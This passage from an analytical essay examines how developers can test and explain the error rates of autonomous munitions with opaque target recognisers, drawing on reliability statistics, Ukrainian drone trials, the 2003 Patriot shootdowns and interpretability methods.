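Developers can tolerate a few failures if they run more trials. With one wrong attack they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and with two about 6,300. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required. It takes more work still to measure the rate precisely instead of only setting an upper bound. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the number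 of randomly chosen test cases as

*n* ≥ (*z* / *d*)² × *p*

where *p* is the measured failure rate, *d* is the permitted error in either direction, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To measure a rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within half of that, testers need roughly 15,400 cases.

Mechanical engineers often need far fewer test runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 faultless runs may be enough to demonstrate 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The formula alone requires 22, so the smaller number must depend on further knowledge or assumptions. Engineers can often supply these for a mechanical part because they know how it wears out. The developers of an opaque recogniser have little comparable knowledge, so they must rely mainly on the number of faultless runs.

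All these numbers assume that the trials are independent, and a test can mislead people most when they are not. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 3,000 images, but they come from 30 flights, each over one field on one afternoon. If the images from a flight tend to be all right or all wrong together, the developers have closer to 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic, because software may be very likely to pass extensive tests without failing even though its true failure rate is too high.

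In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios an assessor should be less confident after a run with no failures than after a run with a few. One possible explanation is that a run with no failures may mean the testers kept repeating the same easy case, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that they reached different ones. Salako and Zhao also found that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, because otherwise even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence.

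That initial confidence needs its own justification. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposes combining Bayesian reasoning, in which people state a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, with virtue epistemology, which judges beliefs by how well the believer formed them. A developer would therefore write down, before the trials, how reliable the weapon is likely to be and why, though the reasons are hard to give when the weapon is opaque.

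The rule of three also applies to each subgroup. If 300 of the 3,000 faultless trials took place in rain, the upper bound for rain is 1 in 100. Five landscapes, four seasons, three kinds of weather and three times of day make 180 combinations, and running 3,000 trials for each would take 540,000 trials. Engineers who understood the recogniser could argue that it responds to tanks in the same way in spring and autumn, and skip a quarter of the trials. If the recogniser is opaque, they have to test it in both seasons or assume that its responses are the same.

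### The same recogniser among fewer targets

Even a correctly measured recogniser has no single rate of wrong attacks, because the rate depends on what else is in the area. Suppose it finds 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of other objects for them, and that munitions attack everything it classifies as an armoured vehicle. If *b* is the proportion of objects that really are armoured vehicles, then

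share of wrong attacks = 0.01(1 − *b*) / [0.01(1 − *b*) + 0.95*b*]

Among 1,000 objects this gives:

| Armoured vehicles | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | about 4% |
| 20 | 19 | about 10 | about 34% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | about 84% |

The recogniser is equally good in all three rows. The number of wrong attacks hardly changes, but the number of correct attacks falls with the number of tanks. A test on a range where every fifth object is a tank would produce the first row. A commander who then launched the munitions over farmland with a few hidden tanks would get results like those in the second or third.

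If there are no tanks in the search area, every attack is on the wrong target. A munition that passes over 300 tractors, cars and lorries, with an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a tank, has a 95 percent chance of attacking one of them. This is one reason to limit the area and duration of a search. The commander also needs an estimate of how many targets are present, which is often what the enemy is trying hardest to hide.

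Developers can raise the recogniser's threshold. Suppose this cuts the share of other objects it mistakes for tanks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the recogniser now finds only 80 percent of the tanks. With 20 tanks among the 1,000 objects, the share of attacks that hit the wrong target falls from 34 percent to about 6 percent. To reach one wrong attack in every 1,000 attacks while still finding 95 percent of the tanks, the recogniser could mistake only about 1 in 50,000 other objects for a tank. To demonstrate that error rate by the rule of three, developers would have to test it on more than 150,000 different harmless objects without one mistake.

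In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado fighter as an incoming missile. Its crew followed the computer's recommendation and shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the autonomous operation of the batteries. Allied aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles in that war, so even a low rate of misclassification was likely to lead to an attack on an allied aircraft eventually.

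### Results from trials and from the field

Ukraine has published the results of a September 2026 trial in which its defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed cluster of defence companies, tested drones that guide themselves to moving vehicles. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the news site Censor.NET, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits. The six that succeeded were recommended for procurement.

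Three attempts give little evidence of a drone's reliability. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and even if a drone hits three times out of three, we can be 95 percent confident only that its hit rate is above 37 percent. The test may still be a reasonable way for a country at war to choose between suppliers quickly. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make drones with AI, so the ministry could hardly give each of them 3,000 attempts.

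But the trial measured how often drones hit the target, not how often they attacked the wrong thing. Neither report mentions a tractor or an ambulance on the course. A contest with no other objects on the course rewards a company for setting a low threshold for locking on, since a drone that locks onto almost anything will find the target and lose no points for mistakes. The ministry stresses that a person decides on the use of force. Its test is easier to defend for drones that a pilot has already pointed at the enemy than for a munition searching 25 square kilometres.

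Field figures from the same war have the same limitation. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American institute that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS found that automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones now often do what used to take eight or nine. In combat, software now recognises targets from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres. These are large improvements, but the figures don't show what the other 20 to 30 percent of drones hit, or whether any of the hits were on the wrong vehicle.

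CSIS reports a false alarm rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones by their sound. That could mean either that 1.6 percent of alarms are false or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm. In the second case, if 10 of every 1,000 sounds come from drones and the system detects them all, about 61 percent of its alarms are false. That rate would make a weapon unusable, but it does little harm in a system whose alarms a person can check.

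Nobody appears to have published how often a weapon that selects its own targets attacks the wrong one in the field. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, and the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final decision to strike to an operator. If that is true, there have been few attacks by such weapons to count. Where armies use them, counting the wrong attacks would require someone to inspect what each weapon destroyed, often behind enemy lines.

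An older American test shows how far a recogniser's accuracy can fall. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding missiles, Defense One reported. The program did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", although the program estimated 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

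Simpson gave no number of trials, and his figures are approximate, so the episode is only an anecdote about one old program. But it does show that a recogniser's score cannot be relied on in unfamiliar conditions. The munition's developers chose its threshold because identifications that scored above it were nearly always right in their tests. From another camera angle, identifications may score just as high but be mostly wrong, and the threshold would then provide no protection when it is most needed.

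### Why a measured rate may not carry over

The Air Force discovered the weakness because somebody tried a second sensor. A weapon in service will meet many changes that nobody has tested, and it may not detect them. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that researchers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but the systems are not necessarily good at working out which context they are in or noticing that it has changed. New terrain is an obvious example, because soil, crops, roofs and farm machinery differ from one country to the next, and any of these differences may affect the recogniser.

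The munition could monitor some changes by comparing the brightness, colours and textures of incoming images with those of its test collection, and not attack if they differ too much. This would be sensible, but someone also has to test the comparison program. It may miss a difference that matters, or stop the weapon so often that its users switch the check off.

The enemy is harder to account for in testing than the landscape or civilian objects such as tractors, because an army under attack studies the weapon and changes its own equipment and behaviour in response. An error rate measured against vehicles that never react therefore applies only to the first days of use. Developers can have another team play the enemy and measure how fast performance falls. This gives commanders some idea of how long a test result remains valid, although no team can try everything that a real enemy will think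 of in two years of war.

Identical weapons do not provide independent evidence either. If 3,000 munitions carry the same frozen recogniser and all fly over the same field, their developers learn only how it performs over that field. But because the munitions share the same weights, and therefore the same flaws, a single error after deployment is more informative. If one munition attacks a bulldozer, an army that finds out in time and investigates promptly can withdraw or correct all the copies.

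After engineers correct a weapon's mistakes, they have to test it again. Retraining may change millions of weights, so a recogniser that no longer mistakes bulldozers for tanks may have started making a different mistake, and the earlier 3,000 trials no longer establish its error rate. Engineers can quickly run the new version on the old images, but if they keep adjusting the recogniser until it passes, they are fitting it to those images, just as training fits it to the training images. They need fresh images for the final check, and an army that retrains its weapons every few weeks will find it hard to collect enough.

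Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty, because they usually update their cars during road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a possible reason for treating the failure rate as constant anyway. A separate safety subsystem that does not use machine learning may prevent most accidents, so the overall rate stays low however the learned parts change. But an update can also change the proportion of failures that the subsystem can catch. A munition could have a comparable safeguard, such as ordinary software that blocks every attack outside the box on the map. This software would work equally well after each retraining, but it would not prevent an attack on an ambulance inside the box.

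Testing weakens the claim that developers of opaque weapons cannot foresee wrong attacks. For a weapon used over open sea against missiles whose speed and path differ from those of anything else nearby, developers may be able to learn how often it attacks the wrong target and in which conditions it does so more often. For a munition used over inhabited farmland, they can learn the error rate only for the farmland, season and enemy in their trials, and they have to guess how much it would change if any of these were different.

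### What rate is good enough

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people ask for the wrong kind of number, because a weapon is reliable only for a given task, in given surroundings and with a given user. Even a rifle is more likely to jam in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine who clears the sand from it may get better results in the desert than a novice in a laboratory. The table above supports his point about surroundings, since the same recogniser can be wrong in 4 percent of its attacks or in 84 percent.

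Wood also distinguishes unreliable weapons from weapons that predictably attack the wrong target in some situations. An anti-radiation missile generally flies to the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are operating and it destroys the civilian one, Wood blames the user, because the missile behaved as expected. He also denies that opacity by itself makes a system unreliable, since combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque but can be highly reliable.

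This argument is persuasive for the missile but less so for the munition, because the marine can see the sand, while nobody in the field can see that wet asphalt has raised a recogniser's error rate. A skilled user can predict the munition's mistakes little better than a novice can, unless the developers have measured the effect and told them about it. If reliability depends on the user's knowledge, as Wood believes, developers who provide only a single average figure have made their weapon less reliable than it could be.

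Somebody still has to choose a limit, and one way is to start from the number of wrong attacks that would be acceptable. An army that expects to make 5,000 attacks a year and would accept an average of one wrong attack needs a rate of 1 in 5,000, which takes 15,000 faultless trials to show. Some wrong attacks are worse than others, so the developers could set a stricter limit for buses and ambulances than for empty tractors and test each separately. This calculation does not settle whether one wrong attack a year is acceptable, and the people who might be in the bus have no part in that decision.

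The pressure will usually be to relax the limit. Maciek Zając thinks that supporters of a ban have not yet made their case, but in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* he suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail proper tests, and that for a time perhaps none will pass. He expects manufacturers and armed forces to respond by demanding lower requirements, and he thinks keeping the requirements high may be the most important task for ethicists who work on these weapons. In the subtitle of *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics asks whether the standard should be "meaningful human certification" instead of control. Certification would make the choice of limit, and the independence of whoever checks it, even more important.

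A popular answer is that the weapon should do at least as well as soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not take revenge. Arkin has never said that existing weapons achieve this. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, notes that supporters of autonomy in weapons have generally made a similar claim, that it will produce ethically better outcomes than human control.

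Supporting it would require measuring two error rates on the same task, and neither is known. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, lists the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital together with two later mistakes: a US strike in Afghanistan in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026 that killed at least 175. These cases show how terrible human errors can be, but working out how often such errors happen would also require the number of comparable strikes that hit the right target and the number of mistakes that nobody discovered. The 2026 strike may not be a purely human error, since some people speculated that an AI model had contributed to it.

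Researchers could get part of the evidence fairly easily by showing soldiers and a recogniser the same few thousand recorded scenes, with the same time limit and rules for attacking, and counting the mistakes of both. No such comparison seems to have been published for an autonomous weapon. Such a test would still be imperfect, because soldiers at a screen are not afraid and cannot wait, move closer or ask someone, as they can in the field. Wood objects to comparing machines directly with people because autonomous weapons also need crews to prepare, maintain and launch them. He would instead compare soldiers who have these weapons with soldiers who have conventional ones.

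Even a favourable comparison might not mean fewer wrongful deaths. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 2 percent, or 20, are wrong. If a cheap munition halves the error rate but the army now makes 10,000 attacks, 100 are wrong. The weapon's developers cannot test whether the army would attack more often, because that depends on its commanders and budget. But they do know whether they are selling the munition as a replacement for something worse or as a way to attack more targets.

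Heather Roff and David Danks doubt that a good record is enough to justify trust in new surroundings. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), they describe a type of trust that depends only on whether something is predictable or reliable, and that suits all kinds of artifacts. Their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* call this thin trust and restrict it to known contexts. Thick trust means knowing why the other party acts as it does, and it extends to situations nobody has seen before. Soldiers need only thin trust in a vehicle but thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation.

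According to Roff and Danks, autonomous weapons fit neither case. They may behave in new ways even in familiar contexts, so thin trust is hard to establish, and they have no human beliefs, desires or reasons to base thick trust on. So, paradoxically, the more autonomous a weapon is, the less soldiers can trust it. Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which may all be needed together: a specialist handler, like those who work with military dogs; training the weapon together with its unit; and a new development and purchasing process that lets everyone involved understand the weapon and its uses.

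Their argument applies best to the machines they expected in the near future, which make plans and adapt to changing circumstances. The munition's frozen recogniser does neither, and thin trust in it could be reasonable within the tested conditions. They restrict thin trust to known contexts, but random sampling can extend it to places where nobody has tested the weapon, as long as those places resemble a random draw from the same list as the tested ones. Suppose developers choose 60 regions at random from all those where the army might fight, and the error rate stays under the limit in every one. The rule of three then suggests that it exceeds the limit in at most 5 percent of the remaining regions.

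The enemy has some control over where and when the fighting happens and will prefer the conditions in which the weapon does worst, so wartime conditions are not a random sample. A handler who has flown the munition over one province for a year may know which fields there cause errors, but has no such experience of a snow-covered forest. To judge whether the weapon's record in the province applies in the forest, somebody has to know which features of an image the recogniser responds to.

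## Explaining a wrong attack

Knowing which image features a recogniser responds to would also help explain its mistakes. Suppose the munition that hunts armoured vehicles dives on a civilian lorry carrying steel pipes along a wet road and kills the driver. Engineers, commanders, investigators and the driver's family will all ask why, but they need different answers, and opacity affects some of these much more than others.

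### What an explanation is for

| Purpose | Who needs it | An answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the fault | Engineers | The training images showed long barrels on tanks but never pipes on lorries |
| Predicting its return | Commanders | On wet roads the recogniser often mistakes lorries with pipes for tanks |
| Judging conduct | Investigators and courts | The engineers knew of the mistake in May and did not warn the commander who launched in June |
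| Answering to victims | The driver's family | An honest account of who launched the munition, what went wrong and what the army has changed |

Engineers need a cause they can change, such as a gap in the training images. Commanders, as Wood argues, mainly need predictability, and a dependable pattern provides it. An inquiry into conduct examines what people knew and did, so even a perfect account of the weights would not show whether the engineers had been careless. The family don't need most of the technical detail, but they need a true account, in words they understand, from someone they have reason to believe.

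O'Sullivan's question, "Why did you kill that person?", serves all four purposes at once. Her claim that opaque weapons leave people with no answer is too strong, because investigators could find out a good deal about the attack on the lorry.

### Investigating the attack on the lorry

Whether investigators can explain a wrong attack depends partly on choices the developers made before the munition flew, because the warhead destroys the computer that holds the evidence. Developers can make the munition transmit its last images, though jamming may block them. They can also put a memory chip in a hardened case, but somebody then has to find it, perhaps behind enemy lines. The record should contain the images, the scores, the time and position, the threshold, the coordinates of the search box and the version of the weights. It should also include some of the objects the munition did not attack,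 so that investigators can compare them with the lorry. Without such a record, investigators may be able to show that a munition hit a lorry, but not whether the recogniser misclassified the lorry or the steering failed while the munition was heading for something else.

Even a complete record does not contain the reasons for a wrong attack. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed an incident involving AI agents in August 2026, it could draw on the agents' own messages, but a recogniser produces no such messages.

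Investigators next replay the recorded images through an identical copy of the recogniser. Say the munition's last three scores were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, all above the threshold of 0.9. If the copy gives the same scores, the recogniser mistook the lorry for an armoured vehicle. If the copy gives 0.2, they should look for corrupted memory or the wrong version of the weights. A replay can therefore show which part of the weapon failed, but it can't explain why the recogniser made a mistake because it only reproduces it.

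Investigators learn more by changing the image and running the recogniser again. The results might look like this:

| Image of the lorry | Score | Would the munition attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, pipes (the original) | 0.94 | Yes |
| Dry road, pipes | 0.92 | Yes |
| Wet road, no pipes | 0.91 | Yes |
| Dry road, no pipes | 0.35 | No |

Someone who changed only one thing at a time would conclude that neither the road nor the pipes mattered. In fact either is enough to keep the score above the threshold. Investigators therefore have to test combinations, and 20 features that can each be present or absent make

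2²⁰ = 1,048,576

of them. A computer can score a million images, but people have to think of the features and make sure that the edited pictures still look like photographs. They should then check the result on real vehicles. If 40 out of 50 other lorries with pipes also score above 0.9 on wet roads, commanders have a warning they can use.

People can find this pattern even though the system is opaque, but they cannot know whether it is complete. The recogniser may respond to any long bright line. If so, a van with a ladder on its roof is also in danger, and adding pictures of pipes to the training data may not fix the fault.

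The training images may reveal where the mistake came from. Perhaps somebody labelled 30 pictures of army lorries towing guns as "armoured vehicle". To find out whether those pictures mattered, engineers can train the recogniser again without them:

influence of the pictures = score after training with them − score after training without them

If the lorry's score falls from 0.94 to 0.60, the influence is 0.34. But training starts from random weights, so two recognisers trained on the same images will differ a little by chance. To test one suspicion, the engineers might need to train ten recognisers with the pictures and ten without to be sure of the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for estimating such influence with less computation. Gaps are harder to trace than bad labels because there are no pictures to remove. Engineers have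 to add pictures of lorries with pipes, retrain and see whether the score drops. This shows them what to change, but they still have to test the changed recogniser from the beginning.

Opacity does not hinder investigators when they examine the orders and the interface. They can find out who drew the search area on the map, what that person knew about civilian traffic, whether the manual mentioned wet roads, and what the screen displayed. A crew that sees "armoured vehicle, 94%" may think there is a 94 percent chance that the object is one, but a raw score is not necessarily a probability. The recogniser's mistake may matter less than a commander's decision to search along the only road out of a town.

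### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and interpretable models

Software can partly automate the search for reasons. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) call an explanation post-hoc if an additional technique produces it after the decision. Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are post-hoc.

A saliency map is a picture of the lorry in which the brightest areas are those where a small change would alter the score most. For each pixel, the program calculates

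saliency = |change in score per unit change in that pixel's brightness|

This is much the same calculation as in training, applied to pixels instead of weights. If the map is bright over the pipes, investigators know where to look, but not which feature of them the network responded to. It may have responded to them as a gun barrel, a straight edge or wet metal, and each possibility calls for different new training images. A map can also be faint in places that matter. Removing the pipes alone lowered the lorry's score by only 0.03, so a method that considers one small change at a time could easily miss their importance.

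A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the munition to leave the lorry alone. The program searches for the new image that is closest to the original and scores below the threshold:

minimise distance(original image, new image), subject to score(new image) < 0.9

Ideally the answer would be "no pipes and a dry road". But an unrestricted search may find a change in the pixels too slight for a person to see, which would not help anyone. Engineers therefore limit the search to realistic changes, and so decide in advance what can count as a reason.

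Several counterfactuals may also be true at once. The munition might not have hit the lorry if the sun had been higher, or if the road had been dry and the driver had carried bricks. A manufacturer can publish whichever it prefers, and one that mentions the driver's load makes his death sound like his own doing. Lima and colleagues warn of this danger in civilian life, where explanations can create a false impression that people had control over an algorithm's decisions about them, and developers could then scapegoat those people or the algorithm.

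An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. A recogniser might, for example, add up points: 3 for tracks, 2 for a long barrel, 2 for a turret and minus 3 for visible wheels. The munition attacks at 5 points or more. If spray hid a lorry's wheels and the recogniser gave it 3 points for tracks and 2 for a barrel, the munition would attack, but investigators could see at once which two findings were wrong. Engineers could then raise the threshold to 7, so that the recogniser would also have to find a turret.

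But a camera supplies pixels, and a program that finds tracks in them is usually another neural network. Investigators would know that the lorry got 3 points for tracks but not why. This is still far more useful than a single score for the whole image. Weapons that classify targets by speed, heading or size can use a readable model throughout, as the older air-defence guns do.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She thinks the explanations may misdescribe the models, and that the practice can cause catastrophic harm. Her objection applies even to a recogniser that classifies 99 percent of images correctly. The statement "this recogniser attacks armoured vehicles and nothing else" would match its behaviour 99 percent of the time, but would be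 false in every case that an investigator would want to explain. A more detailed explanation could have the same defect, which would be harder to notice.

Defenders of opaque networks reply that these networks are more accurate at some tasks. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. Developers could find out which kind of recogniser is more accurate for a particular weapon by building both and giving them the same test. A developer who has never tried an interpretable model has little basis for calling opacity unavoidable.

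### Reading the network itself

Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious approach that tries to work out what the trained network computes. Researchers study the numbers that pass between its layers, looking for features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to something a person can recognise. They also look for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a recognisable procedure. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who visualised an image network in 2014 found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

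For the lorry, engineers would hope to find a pattern inside the recogniser that appears whenever a gun barrel is in view, and to show that pipes produce it too. They could then set that pattern to zero, run the recogniser again and see whether the score falls. If it did, they would have evidence of a mechanism and could predict, before a munition attacked a van, that ladders and drainpipes would cause the same mistake.

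The methods have improved quickly. By mid-2024 researchers could use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations inside language models with billions of weights into simpler components called features. The munition's recogniser may have only a few million weights, so its size is probably not the main obstacle to applying these methods.

It is harder to know whether an interpretation is right. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, explains that a single unit in a network often encodes several unrelated concepts, and that people can interpret the same circuit in more than one way. They may mistake their own explanation for the network's actual computation. Interpretation is also slow because a specialist has to analyse each case separately, and few people outside research have used it.

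Results from 2026 are no more decisive. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) concludes that the mechanisms behind the failures of AI agents in realistic settings remain largely unknown. It also cites a complaint that few findings in the field have led to concrete improvements. Those agents run on language models and carry out long tasks, whereas a recogniser only classifies images, so the attack on the lorry may be easier to explain. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether present methods are sufficient for the failures that testing handles badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. At present, engineers might well find a plausible mechanism for the attack on the lorry, but they could not show that it was the whole mechanism.

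### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators had an easier task with the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its software was conventional, so they could read the criteria it used to classify targets.

The first aircraft, the British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them. The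 aircraft did not reply to the signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and only one of them, the classification criteria, was in the Patriot's software. The others were the rules of engagement, the crew's doctrine and training, the battery's procedures for identifying friendly aircraft, the Tornado's faulty transponder, the planning of flight routes, misleading instructions to aircrew, and "autonomous" operation. The battery's operation was "autonomous" because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, not because of its software. The crew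 had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

Investigators could have found seven of these eight factors even if the Patriot had used an opaque recogniser. Finding the eighth required a readable list of criteria, which a learned recogniser does not have. The board could see that the Tornado's descent fitted the criteria and conclude that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

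The Americans gave a shorter explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures. This is compatible with the British findings, but relatives who heard only the American version might think the fault lay entirely with the aircraft.

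Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes in *Patriot Wars* a precaution that commanders took after the loss of the Tornado. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the precaution had left the battery in automatic mode, the order made the first available launcher fire. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

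Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made them more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain how they had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. Even when software is readable, investigators may still be unable to explain an attack fully, especially if they lack evidence of what operators saw on their screens and meant by an order.

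*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests before the deaths had shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training never covered it. Three airmen died even though engineers could read the software and testers had found the weakness, so being able to explain a fault prevents deaths only if somebody acts on the explanation in time.

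### Human minds and unexplained medicines

Some writers think that critics of opaque weapons ask for accurate explanations that people cannot provide either. Kovite bases this reply on psychology experiments. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but none of them gave the words as a reason, and some said that they liked the box. In another, researchers asked people which of two women in photographs was more attractive, sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and then asked for reasons. People noticed the swap only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

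Kovite concludes that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, and that explainable AI could become easier to understand and correct than a soldier. The experiments are a good reason not to take a soldier's word for why he fired, but investigators can also use radio recordings, orders and other witnesses. At Kunduz, when a crew member asked about civilians, the reply was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite quotes this as an example of circular reasoning. Whatever the speaker was thinking, the recording reveals an error that trainers can teach others to avoid. A recogniser's record contains images and scores, but no intermediate step that anyone could criticise.

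Investigators can also use what they know about people in general to explain a soldier's mistake. Kovite suggests that the soldiers who mistook girls with sickles for fighters were expecting an attack, because they had come under fire in that area every day for a week. This explanation is partly a guess, but a commander can use it by taking extra care with any unit that has come under similar fire. Knowledge of people does not help much in explaining the errors of a recogniser that responds to wet asphalt.

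Her hope for explainable AI also depends on the explanations being accurate. She quotes a warning, from a paper produced under a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that it is unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limitations they cannot understand. She uses the warning against human explanations, which is fair, but it applies equally to a saliency map on a commander's screen.

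Medicine provides a better reply, because a clinical trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer returns, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

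On this view, insisting on explanations can lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque recogniser causes 1 wrong attack in 1,000 and an interpretable one causes 3. Over 5,000 attacks, an army that chose the interpretable recogniser would make 15 wrong attacks instead of 5. It would be difficult to justify the ten additional attacks to the victims' families by saying that the army could explain them.

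But patients can usually refuse a drug, and they take it for their own benefit, whereas the lorry driver could not refuse the attack and gained nothing from it. Drug trials also resemble the drug's later use more closely than weapons tests resemble combat. Patients in a clinic may be older or sicker than those in the trial, but most diseases do not adapt to treatment, while an enemy studies a weapon and changes tactics. Bacteria can become resistant, so doctors have to keep watching for resistance, but they can follow up their patients. Nobody may ever inspect what a munition hit.

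Another medical case shows why reasons matter when conditions change. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rating to send them home would have put them in great danger. Someone who knew the reason for the rating could foresee this, but someone who knew only the network's accuracy under the old practice could not.

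The medical reply therefore succeeds where tests closely resemble use, as they may over open sea. In those conditions, a well-measured error rate can largely replace an explanation. Over inhabited farmland, developers need explanations to judge how far their test results still apply, and an opaque recogniser provides only partial ones. The duty to tell a victim's family what happened remains in both settings.

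### How much explanation to require

Some campaigners want to turn that duty into law. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, argues that systems nobody can understand or explain make it harder to predict outcomes and to hold anyone accountable, and that this matters especially for weapons because the harm is so severe. It points out that civilian rules already impose such duties on the design of automated systems and on the response to people they harm. A legal requirement of explicability would prohibit some kinds of weapon. For the rest, it would give states something to check during development and make it easier to judge a weapon's use afterwards.

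It would be strange to give someone refused a loan a stronger right to an explanation than the family of someone killed by mistake. But a requirement to explain mistaken attacks must specify how much detail is enough. Requiring a full account of how the recogniser works would rule out nearly every learned recogniser, including any that protect ships from missiles, while letting an army comply by publishing a saliency map would achieve very little.

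In 2021, NATO's defence ministers agreed principles for the responsible use of AI, which include explainability and traceability and under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable". An output is traceable if somebody can link it to the inputs behind it, and explainable if somebody can also put that link into meaningful words. Replaying the munition's images makes the attack on the lorry traceable, but the attack is explainable only if investigators can truthfully add something like "the recogniser responded to the pipes as it does to a gun barrel".

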